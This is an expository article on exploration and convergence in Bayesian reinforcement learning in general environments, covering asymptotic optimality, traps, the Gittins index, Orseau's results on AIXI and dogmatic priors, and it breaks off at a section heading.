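# Whether rational Bayesian agents explore enough: exploration incentives and convergence in general environments

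## Agents, environments and what counts as learning to act well

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward in an environment they do not know. At each step, the agent can exploit, by taking the action that looks best given what it knows, or explore, by trying an action that looks worse in case it turns out to be better. Exploring gives up reward now and may cause permanent damage, but an agent that explores too little may keep acting poorly forever.

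Most of the theory simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent sees everything relevant, that the world has finitely many states, and that every mistake is recoverable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) drops all three assumptions. In the general environments it studies, the agent may never meet the same situation twice, may not fully observe its current situation, and may be unable to leave it. It is not obvious what "learning to act well" should mean in such environments. Researchers have proposed several criteria, and an agent can meet one without meeting another.

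### The cycle of action, observation and reward

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a score from a human supervisor. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$.

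A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action after any history, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action, $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. The true environment is written $\mu$. A policy is fixed, but it can still describe an agent that learns, because its input is the whole history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that one policy can behave quite differently on long histories than on short ones, and that its behavior can also depend on what those histories suggest about the world.

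The simplest environments are multi-armed bandits, in which each action, or arm, gives reward at its own fixed rate regardless of what happened before. In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the current action and the latest observation, which serves as the state. In general environments, they may depend on the entire history. Cohen and colleagues give an example with no observations, in which the reward is 1 if the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current time step, and 0 otherwise. This environment has no recurring states for an agent to find, but a short program can compute it.

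Most of this theory uses the class of all environments with that last property, computability, including environments that involve chance. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) justify this choice with a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a computer with access to random noise could in principle simulate the physical universe. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis has no reason to consider a larger class.

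The set-up idealises by assuming that the true environment belongs to the class the agent considers, and that the agent is separate from the environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. The second assumption fits a chess program well but a robot less well, because the robot's circuits are part of the world it acts in.

### Discounting and value

An infinite stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so the agent weights the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t$ chosen to make the total weight finite. Let $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ be the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is the expected discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

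$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right)$$

The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy reaches from that history. Without the division by $\Gamma_t$, the value of every policy would shrink to zero as the remaining weight ran out, so any two policies would look equally good in the long run.

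The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the discount weight, that is, the smallest $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, this ratio is $\gamma^k$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the horizon must cover 99% of the weight, then $0.9^k \le 0.01$, so $k$ must be at least $\ln 0.01/\ln 0.9 \approx 43.7$. The horizon is therefore 44 steps at every time $t$.

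Under some other discounts, the horizon grows with time. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, which Lattimore and Hutter also study, the weight remaining at step $t$ is exactly $1/t$, and 99% of it lies within the next $99t$ steps. Such an agent looks 9,900 steps ahead at step 100 and 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. The horizon directly affects exploration because an experiment whose rewards arrive only after the horizon is worth almost nothing to the agent.

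### Beliefs about an unknown environment

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a weight $w(\nu) > 0$ for every environment in its class, with the weights summing to 1. The average of all the environments under these weights is the Bayesian mixture,

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu ,$$

and it gives the agent's overall prediction of what will follow from what it does. After a history $h_{<t}$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

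$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\xi(h_{<t})}$$

Here $\nu(h_{<t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken. An environment gains weight if it assigns this record a higher probability than the mixture does, and loses weight if it assigns a lower one. A single wrong prediction eliminates a deterministic environment, while a surprising observation only lowers the weight of a stochastic one.

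The Bayes-optimal agent always follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$. Leike cautions that this agent still explores whenever its beliefs make exploring worthwhile, rather than only exploiting, because a policy's value under $\xi$ accounts for how the agent would later use what it learned.

For example, an agent chooses between two arms. It knows that the first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the first possibility. A single pull of the unknown arm therefore has an expected reward of 0.4, less than the known arm's 0.5. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the plan "try it once, then keep whichever arm is better" is worth 1 if the unknown arm is good. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing for one step and then 0.5 forever, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The plan's value is $0.4 \times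 1 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.67$, against 0.5 for staying with the known arm, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the widest case. It is the Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains every computable environment and whose prior gives environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. An environment that needs ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the prior as the belief that simple explanations are more likely to be correct than complex ones, and AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible "in a sense", though no computer can run it. The qualification is needed because program length depends on the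 programming language, so each universal language defines its own AIXI, which is optimal only under its own prior. AIXI is still useful in theory because, if it explores too little, the cause can't be limited computing power or too narrow a set of hypotheses.

### Accurate about what it does, not about what it leaves untried

Bayesian learning works very well for pure prediction, where nobody acts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it with two observers who have different priors and watch the same stream of data forever. Their forecasts of the entire future come to agree, provided the first observer has not ruled out anything that the second considers possible (a condition called absolute continuity). If the second observer's beliefs are replaced by the true process, the first observer's forecasts converge to the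 true probabilities.

The Bayesian mixture meets the condition automatically. Since $\xi$ contains $\mu$ with weight $w(\mu)$, it gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, so any event that is possible under $\mu$ is also possible under $\xi$. With the simplicity prior, the mixture can also learn with few errors. Leike cites a bound for sequences generated by a deterministic program. The total number of wrong predictions, over all time, is at most about 1.4 times the program's length in bits, or about 1,400 errors for a 1,000-bit program.

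Now let the predictor act. Fix any policy $\pi$ and let it generate the history in the true environment. The combined process of policy and environment is again a stream of data, the theorem applies to it, and the forecasts merge. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's estimate of a policy's value can be off by no more than the largest error in its probabilities. It follows that, with probability 1,

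$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 .$$

Leike calls this on-policy value convergence. The agent comes to know what its own way of behaving is worth.

The same $\pi$ appears in both terms and also generates the history, and that is the catch. The result gives no assurance about off-policy predictions, those about what would have followed from some other course of action. Bayes' rule makes the reason plain. For two environments $\nu$ and $\rho$, the ratio of their posterior weights is

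$$\frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}{w(\rho \mid h_{<t})} = \frac{w(\nu)}{w(\rho)} \cdot \frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\rho(h_{<t})} .$$

If the two environments differ only in what follows an action the agent never takes, the last fraction is always 1, so more data never changes the ratio.

Suppose there are two arms, and the agent believes that each pays out at a rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with even odds and independently of the other. It pulls only the first arm, 30 times, and wins 10 times. Each loss doubles the odds in favour of the low rate and each win halves them, so the odds that the first arm's rate is 1/3 are now $2^{20-10}$, or 1,024 to 1. The agent's beliefs about the second arm have not changed, and they would not change even after 30 million pulls of the first arm.

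A Bayes-optimal agent with these particular beliefs would not stay with the first arm, since it expects a reward of 1/2 from the second, but an agent with different beliefs might. In the earlier case of the known arm and the unknown one, if the probability that the unknown arm is good is lowered from 0.4 to 0.05, trying it is worth $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.45 \approx 0.48$, less than the 0.5 from the known arm. The agent then predicts everything it experiences perfectly, but it never pulls the unknown arm and so never gets the evidence that could change its mind, even if that arm in fact gives a reward of 1 every time.

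More exploration would close the gap in knowledge. If an agent keeps trying every course of action, all of them become part of its own policy, so the merging result covers them too. But the agent may lose reward by trying them.

### Traps and regret

A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the reward the agent can reach, whatever it does afterwards. For example, a robot that drives off a cliff cannot start again. Video games, on which researchers test many learning algorithms, have no traps from the learner's perspective because the game restarts after a loss.

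The usual way to exclude traps is to assume that the environment is ergodic. Leike defines a decision process as ergodic if, under every policy, the expected number of steps from any state to any other is finite. A weaker condition, weak communication, requires only that for each pair of states some policy gets from one to the other in finite expected time. Cohen and colleagues use "ergodic" more loosely, for environments in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. The difference between the two definitions of "ergodic" matters little for traps, because under either one the agent can always return to a state it has left.

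How much damage a trap does depends on how one keeps score. Regret is the expected total reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy followed from the start:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\left(\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right) - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\left(\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right)$$

Rewards here are not discounted. Some regret is unavoidable while an agent learns. On a bandit with $k$ arms, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{km}$ after $m$ steps. Regret of this order is tolerable because the average regret per step still goes to zero as $m$ grows. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines a class of environments as learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than $m$.

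By that standard general environments are not learnable, and a two-environment example that Leike takes from Hutter proves it. In the first environment, an agent that opens with $\alpha$ lands in "hell", where every later reward is 0, while an agent that opens with $\beta$ lands in "heaven", where every later reward is 1. In the second environment the two actions swap places. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first action. If it picks $\alpha$, its regret is 0 in one environment and $m$ in the other. Tossing a coin does not help, because the regret is then $m/2$ in both. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by taking the first action, and that action is irreversible.

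### Asymptotic optimality

If regret asks too much, one can forgive the past and ask only that the agent end up acting well. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

goes to zero as $t$ grows. Lattimore and Hutter introduced two versions, and later work added a third:

- Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1.
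- Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1.
- Under asymptotic optimality in mean, the expectation of the gap goes to zero. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this amounts to saying that the probability of a gap larger than any fixed size goes to zero. Nothing in the definition says how fast.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate strong and weak asymptotic optimality with a two-armed bandit. The good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and the poor arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. The optimal policy always pulls the good arm, for a value of 2/3. Strong asymptotic optimality requires that the probability of the policy picking the good arm go to 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls spent on the good arm go to 1.

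Consider an agent that pulls the poor arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. It pulls the poor arm 20 times in its first million steps, and its average gap tends to zero, so on this bandit it behaves as weak asymptotic optimality requires. It fails the strong version because the gap itself does not tend to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the current step has a tenth of the total weight, so the gap rises to about $0.1 \times 1/3 \approx 0.03$ at every power of two.

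Lattimore and Hutter summarize the difference by saying that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one may keep exploring ever more rarely. This description suits the deterministic policies they study, but it is too strict for randomized ones. An agent that pulls the poor arm at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ will, with probability 1, pull it infinitely often, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound. Yet its probability of choosing the good arm goes to 1, so the gap goes to zero in the strong sense.

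A third agent separates convergence in mean from both of the others. Time is divided into stretches of doubling length, and at the start of the $k$-th stretch the agent decides, with probability $1/k$, to pull the poor arm for the whole stretch. The probability that the agent is in such a stretch tends to zero, so the expected gap does too. But bad stretches keep occurring, and each is as long as all the time before it, so the average gap repeatedly rises back to about 1/6.

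| Behaviour on the two-armed bandit | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor arm at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Poor arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| Poor arm for the whole $k$-th stretch with probability $1/k$ | no | yes | no |

Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two criteria, neither of which implies the other. The table covers only one bandit, but to be asymptotically optimal in any of these senses, an agent must meet the corresponding criterion in every environment in its class, without knowing which one it is in.

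In all three versions, both terms of the gap start from $h_{<t}$, the position the agent has actually reached. If the agent in the heaven and hell example chooses hell, then from the second step on its value is 0, the best value attainable from where it stands is also 0, and the gap is 0. Its regret still grows by 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally". Lattimore and Hutter noticed the problem when they wrote the definition, and thought it an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that are not ergodic. Leike later identified a condition, recoverability, under which asymptotic optimality does lead to low regret, but environments with traps like this one do not meet it.

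An agent can therefore satisfy the definition either by learning to act well or by ruining its prospects so thoroughly that its later choices make no difference. The agent that gave the unknown arm a 5% chance does neither. If that arm pays 1 every time, the agent has a gap of 0.5 forever and a regret of $m/2$, even though it made no error of reasoning. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, which has far richer beliefs, would at least be weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it can stop exploring too. Whether a rational Bayesian agent explores enough also depends on what the exploration is meant to achieve.

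## Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

The Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected discounted reward and gets no extra reward for learning. It experiments only while the reward it expects to gain from better later choices makes up for the reward it expects to give up by experimenting.

### What information is worth

Under geometric discounting, the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards is

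$$Q^*_\xi(h_{<t},a) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(1-\gamma)\,r_t + \gamma\,V^*_\xi(h_{<t+1})\,\big|\,h_{<t}\,a\big].$$

Information enters the calculation only through the history $h_{<t+1}$. This history includes the new observation and reward, so the agent judges its future by the beliefs it will hold after seeing them.

In the earlier example, the known arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the unknown arm gives either 1 every time, with probability $p$, or 0 every time. Pulling the unknown arm once gives up $(1-\gamma)(0.5-p)$ in expected immediate reward. If the arm proves good, the agent earns an extra 0.5 at every later step, so the expected discounted gain is $\gamma p \times 0.5$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss and gain are equal at $p = 1/11$, which is why the agent tries the arm at $p = 0.4$ but not at $p = 0.05$. A higher discount factor lowers this threshold, to 1/101 for $\gamma = 0.99$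 and 1/1001 for $\gamma = 0.999$, but the threshold stays above zero for any discount factor below 1.

Information is also valuable to the agent only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose instead that the unknown arm pays either 0.4 every time or 0 every time, with even odds. One pull would remove all the agent's uncertainty about the arm, but the agent would still prefer the arm that pays 0.5 whatever it learned, so it never pulls the unknown arm. An agent that separately valued reducing uncertainty might pull it.

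### The Gittins index

With several uncertain arms, the agent has to compare plans that switch between them as results come in, and the number of such plans grows rapidly. In the 1970s John Gittins found that the problem splits into one small calculation per arm if the arms are independent, discounting is geometric, and an arm's state changes only when the agent pulls it. An arm's Gittins index is the sure reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and playing the arm with the option to switch to that reward later. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

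For the arm that pays 1 or 0 forever, the index $g$ solves $g = p + (1-p)\gamma g$, so $g = p/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 0.87 for $p = 0.4$ and 0.34 for $p = 0.05$. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the part of the index above the expected immediate reward the "learning component". It is 0.47 for $p = 0.4$ and 0.29 for $p = 0.05$. At $p = 0.05$ the agent values exploration highly, since the index is almost seven times the arm's expected reward, but the index is still below 0.5.

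An agent that looks only one step ahead can misjudge the value of information, as a search problem that Scully and Terenin work through shows. A searcher has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open, and may keep only one prize. The first closed box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. Opening one box and then stopping gains 1 on average with the first box and 0.6 with the second. Yet the best plan opens the second box first, for an expected 11.4 against 11.3 in the other order. The indices, 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, give the right order if the searcher starts with the higher one. They also show when to stop. A searcher who holds a prize of 14 should leave the second box shut because 14 exceeds its index, even though the box contains 18 one time in five.

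### Settling on the worse arm

An arm's index depends only on that arm's record, so it does not change while the agent pulls another arm. If the other arm's index stays higher, the agent never returns to the first.

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) brought this problem to economics. In its model, a seller can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely customers are to buy at either. Rothschild proved that a seller who experiments optimally ends up charging one price forever, and that with positive probability this is the less profitable price.

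For example, an agent might choose between an arm that always pays 0.5 and an arm that pays 1 with a probability of either 2/3 or 1/3, each equally likely, and 0 otherwise. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal plan is to play the uncertain arm until losses outnumber wins by two, then switch permanently to the sure one. If the uncertain arm's true rate is 2/3, losses will ever get two ahead with probability $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$, and the optimal agent will then have abandoned the better arm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it waits until losses are five ahead, and the probability falls to 1/32. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found that discounting also leads the optimal agent to learn incompletely in a general class of bandit problems.

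In these bandits, every experiment sacrifices at least some minimum amount of expected reward. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) shows that an agent may fail to learn the truth even when it is free to run very small experiments that sacrifice very little. In this "learning trap", the agent's actions become less and less informative and converge to one that provides no information, while its beliefs converge to a point short of certainty.

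Consider a seller who can set any price $x$ and knows that the probability of a sale is $0.5 - b(x - 0.5)$, where $b$ is either 1.5 (steep demand) or 0.5 (flat demand). At a price of 0.5, customers buy half the time in both cases, so the seller learns nothing about $b$ from sales. If the seller thinks the two cases are equally likely, 0.5 is also the price with the highest expected revenue.

Suppose the seller starts with probability 0.6 on steep demand and, for simplicity, cares only about the current customer. When the belief is near 1/2, the price is near 0.5 and the evidence is weak. A sale multiplies the belief's distance from 1/2 by about 1.125 and a missed sale multiplies it by about 0.875, each about half the time. A sale and a missed sale together therefore shrink the distance to about 0.984 of what it was. Loertscher and McLennan describe this pull towards the uninformative point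 as a ratchet. The belief never crosses 1/2, and it eventually converges to either 1 or 1/2. Bayes' rule keeps its expected value at 0.6, so it converges to 1 with probability 0.2 and to 1/2 with probability 0.8. If demand is flat, the seller is certain to end up at the uninformative price, earning 0.25 per customer when a price of 0.75 would earn 0.28.

A seller who cares about the future would experiment more. McLennan proved in 1984 that learning can still fail when there are two hypotheses, and the 2012 paper extends this result to any number. The extension holds for discount factors close to zero, so it leaves open how often very patient agents fail to learn. Learning can be even harder if the people under study react to the experiment. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, buyers who place a low value on the product may reject even a low price to prove that their valuation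 is low, and the seller's best choice is often to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

### An agent that stops too soon

In all these cases the unknown quantity is fixed, so enough testing would settle it. In a general environment an action that has failed a hundred times may begin to pay tomorrow. Cohen and colleagues show the consequence in an example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and time starting at 0. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 before some date $i$ and 1 from that date on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "never" and probability

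$$w(\nu_i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to each date $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, which comes to 1/4 for date 0, 1/12 for date 1, and so on.

At time 0, consider the plan of trying the risky action once, keeping it if it pays, and otherwise playing safe forever. It is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

against 0.5 for always playing safe. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore cannot simply play safe from the start.

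Now suppose the agent takes the risky action at time 100 and gets 0. This rules out every date up to 100. The later dates had a total prior weight of 1/204 and "never" had 102/204, so the agent's belief in "never" is now 102/103. Playing safe does not change that belief, because the safe action pays 1/2 whatever the date is. At any later time, another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

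The 0.45 is the most the agent can get if the risky action never gives a reward, since it gets nothing for one step and 1/2 on every step after that. The 1 is an upper bound that assumes full reward in every other case. Even so, the total is below 0.5.

If the true date is 150, the agent does nearly as well as possible at first. At time 101, the best policy would play safe for another 49 steps, and switching after that adds less than 0.003 to its value. From time 150 on, the best policy earns 1 at every step and the agent earns 1/2, so the gap is 0.5 forever. By time 10,000, the agent has missed out on about 4,925 units of reward. Its belief that the date is 150 stays at about 1 in 23,000 because nothing it does can test that belief.

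Cohen and colleagues compare chosen policies without computing the Bayes-optimal one. For instance, waiting until time 2 and then trying once is worth about 0.627, which is better than trying at time 0, because the probability that the date has arrived rises from 1/4 to 3/8. But after a failure at time 100, the ceiling of 0.455 applies to every plan that starts with another try, so a Bayes-optimal agent then plays safe forever. The same calculation gives a ceiling below 0.5 after a failure at time 9 or any later time.

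### Orseau's theorems

The agent in that example has a hand-picked prior. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but Orseau's 2010 refutation of Hutter's conjecture showed that AIXI is still not weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau extended the work in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

The result holds for any Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all deterministic computable environments, whatever positive weights its prior gives them. The prior must be static, meaning that the agent sets its weights once and afterwards changes them only by Bayes' rule. The discount function must be computable. The proof finds an environment in which the agent stops exploring, then alters that environment where the agent no longer looks:

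1. In environment $\mu$, action $\beta$ pays 1/2. Action $\alpha$ leads into a corridor of zero rewards and then back to the start. A corridor entered at step $t$ is so long that only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight remains at its end. On entering, the agent's true value is therefore at most $1/t$.
2. Suppose that the agent enters the corridor infinitely often. Its estimates of its own policy's value become accurate, so its estimate on entering must also go to zero.
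3. The agent could instead take $\beta$ forever. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted everything correctly, its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w(\mu)$. The plan of always taking $\beta$ is therefore always worth at least $w(\mu)/2$ in the mixture.
4. A Bayes-optimal agent never chooses a plan that it values below another one open to it. It must therefore stop entering the corridor after some step $t_0$.
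5. Let the true environment be $\nu$, which matches $\mu$ up to $t_0$ and from then on pays 1 whenever the agent takes $\alpha$. A program can contain the number $t_0$, so $\nu$ is computable and the agent's prior gives it some weight. But the agent has the same history in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it goes on taking $\beta$.

From $t_0$ on, the agent earns 1/2 at every step when it could earn 1. The average gap therefore goes to 1/2, so the agent fails even the weak criterion. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, in which the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and never finds out that something better has become available.

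Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way. They compare it with theorems from the 1980s in which passive Bayesian learners fail to converge on the truth, though the details are very different.

The theorem gives one bad environment for each prior and no value for $t_0$, so it does not imply that AIXI does badly in most environments, or soon. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-20}$, for example, the contradiction in step 4 arises only when the agent's estimate on entering the corridor drops below about one in two million.

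Hutter showed earlier that in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit, and this result still holds. Exploring such an environment to any given level of confidence takes a roughly fixed number of steps, which become a negligible share of the horizon as it grows. Similarly, a discount factor closer to 1 lowers the threshold for trying an unknown arm. A growing horizon doesn't help in Orseau's corridor, because the corridor gets longer too, so a more patient agent also needs more steps to explore it. With a bounded horizon, a sufficiently pessimistic prior can stop the agent from exploring even in the ergodic case.

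In the abstract of the 2013 paper, Orseau calls AIXI's behavior "still the most rational one", and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when more exploration does not seem worth the risk. In $\mu$, an agent that kept entering the corridor would keep losing reward. The theorem shows that an agent cannot both maximize expected reward under a fixed prior and eventually act optimally in every computable environment.

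### Does Bayes-optimal planning contain curiosity?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that AIXI-style planning "inherently includes a drive to reduce uncertainty about the environment", which they identify with curiosity. They also write that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment that its prior gives positive weight. Orseau's theorem, which they do not cite, contradicts the second claim.

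Hayashi and Takahashi's argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions and picks the action that looks best if it goes on behaving as predicted, rather than searching through all possible futures. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the divergence between these self-predictions and the optimal policy. They show that variational empowerment consists of this penalty, with its sign reversed, and empowerment itself, which is the mutual information between an agent's actions and their consequences. As Self-AIXI's predictions approach the optimal policy, the penalty shrinks and variational empowerment rises.

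Maximizing empowerment differs from reducing uncertainty about the environment, because empowerment measures control, and an agent can have control with nothing left to learn. If an agent knows that each of two switches lights a different lamp, it has one bit of empowerment because its choice determines which lamp comes on, but it learns nothing by pressing one. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed at every step whatever the agent does, the agent can learn about the bias but has no empowerment.

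The convergence result that Hayashi and Takahashi rely on has a different problem. It is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_\mu\left[V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\right] = 0,$$

where $\pi_S$ is Self-AIXI's policy. Both values are values in the mixture $\xi$, so the result establishes that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI by the agent's own beliefs. It does not establish that either agent does well in $\mu$. If AIXI has stopped exploring, Self-AIXI can satisfy the equation by stopping too.

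The claim is right in a narrower sense, because a Bayes-optimal planner does value information. In a bandit, the learning component of the Gittins index measures that value. But the planner values information only for the reward it expects to gain by using it, so it can leave an uncertainty unresolved forever. By definition, the difference inside the limit above is zero at every step for a Bayes-optimal agent. This includes the agent that gave up on the risky action at time 100, even after time 150, when it earns half of what it could.

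## Prior beliefs that make exploration look dangerous

The agents in the previous section stopped exploring because they expected to lose more reward by exploring than they would gain. A Bayes-optimal agent may never start exploring if it believes from the outset that any unfamiliar action will ruin it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior that has this effect on AIXI. The prior still gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight, so the agent has not ruled out the true environment.

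### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary mixture $\xi$, a small number $\varepsilon > 0$, and any computable policy $\pi$, however bad. They define an environment $\nu$ that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as every action matches $\pi$. From the first action that departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever, as in the "hell" of the earlier two-environment example.

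This environment, $\nu$, belongs to AIXI's class. Leike and Hutter define the class to include environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and $\xi$ is one of them. A program only has to check each action against $\pi$ to turn $\xi$ into $\nu$.

The dogmatic prior puts most of its weight on $\nu$:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The two weights sum to less than 1, which Leike and Hutter allow, and only their ratio matters. Every environment in $\xi$ is still in $\xi'$, with its old weight multiplied by $\varepsilon/2$.

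Now let the agent follow $\pi$ for a while, producing a history $h$. Both components give this history the same probability, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$, so Bayes' rule yields

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad w(\xi \mid h) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The history cancels out, as it did for the arm that the agent never pulled, so after a million steps of obedience the agent still considers hell exactly as likely as it did at the start.

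Following $\pi$ has the same value, $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, under both components. Deviating from it has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon) < \varepsilon$. The action that $\pi$ prescribes is therefore the only optimal one whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent assigns hell a probability of $1/1.1 \approx 0.909$. Departing from $\pi$ is therefore worth at most 0.091, while following it is worth more than 0.1 as long as the theorem's condition holds. Suppose $\pi$ always pulls the first of two arms, which always gives a reward of 0.2, while the second always gives 1. Once the agent has learned the first arm's reward, it keeps pulling that arm because it expects at most 0.091 from switching, and so it gets a fifth of the reward it could.

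A single pull of the second arm would refute $\nu$, which assigns probability zero to any reward above 0 after a departure. But the bound of 0.091 already includes the benefit of learning that $\nu$ is false, because it assumes that the agent would get full reward forever if hell did not exist. Making the agent more patient does not help either, because hell lasts forever and the discount factor therefore does not appear in the bound. In the earlier bandit, a failed try lost the agent only one step of reward.

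### When the agent breaks out

The agent departs from $\pi$ only when it expects very little reward from obeying. Suppose, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that the reward from obeying falls to 0.05 per step and the agent expects it to stay there. If the best alternative would be worth 0.8 without the threat of hell, departing is worth $0.8 \times 0.091 \approx 0.073$, so the agent departs. If the alternative would be worth only 0.5, departing is worth about 0.045, so the agent keeps obeying. Once the agent departs and receives any reward, its beliefs are those of the ordinary mixture $\xi$.

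The agent can therefore follow a bad policy indefinitely if that policy earns moderate reward. Leike and Hutter's example is a sequence prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior averages 1/3, less than it would get by tossing a coin. The agent can likewise get stuck on any bandit arm, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, that gives positive expected reward.

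An agent that looks only one step ahead does succeed at sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter call it so hedonistic that "no threat of hell can deter it". The agent values obeying $\pi$ only at the probability that $\pi$ predicts the next bit correctly. When it expects $\pi$ to get the next bit wrong, it loses almost nothing by deviating, and then discovers that hell does not exist.

Leike notes that a Bayesian agent that explores too little can still learn enough from the history of a policy that explores enough. The agent can get such a history by, for example, deferring to a mentor.

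### The indifference prior

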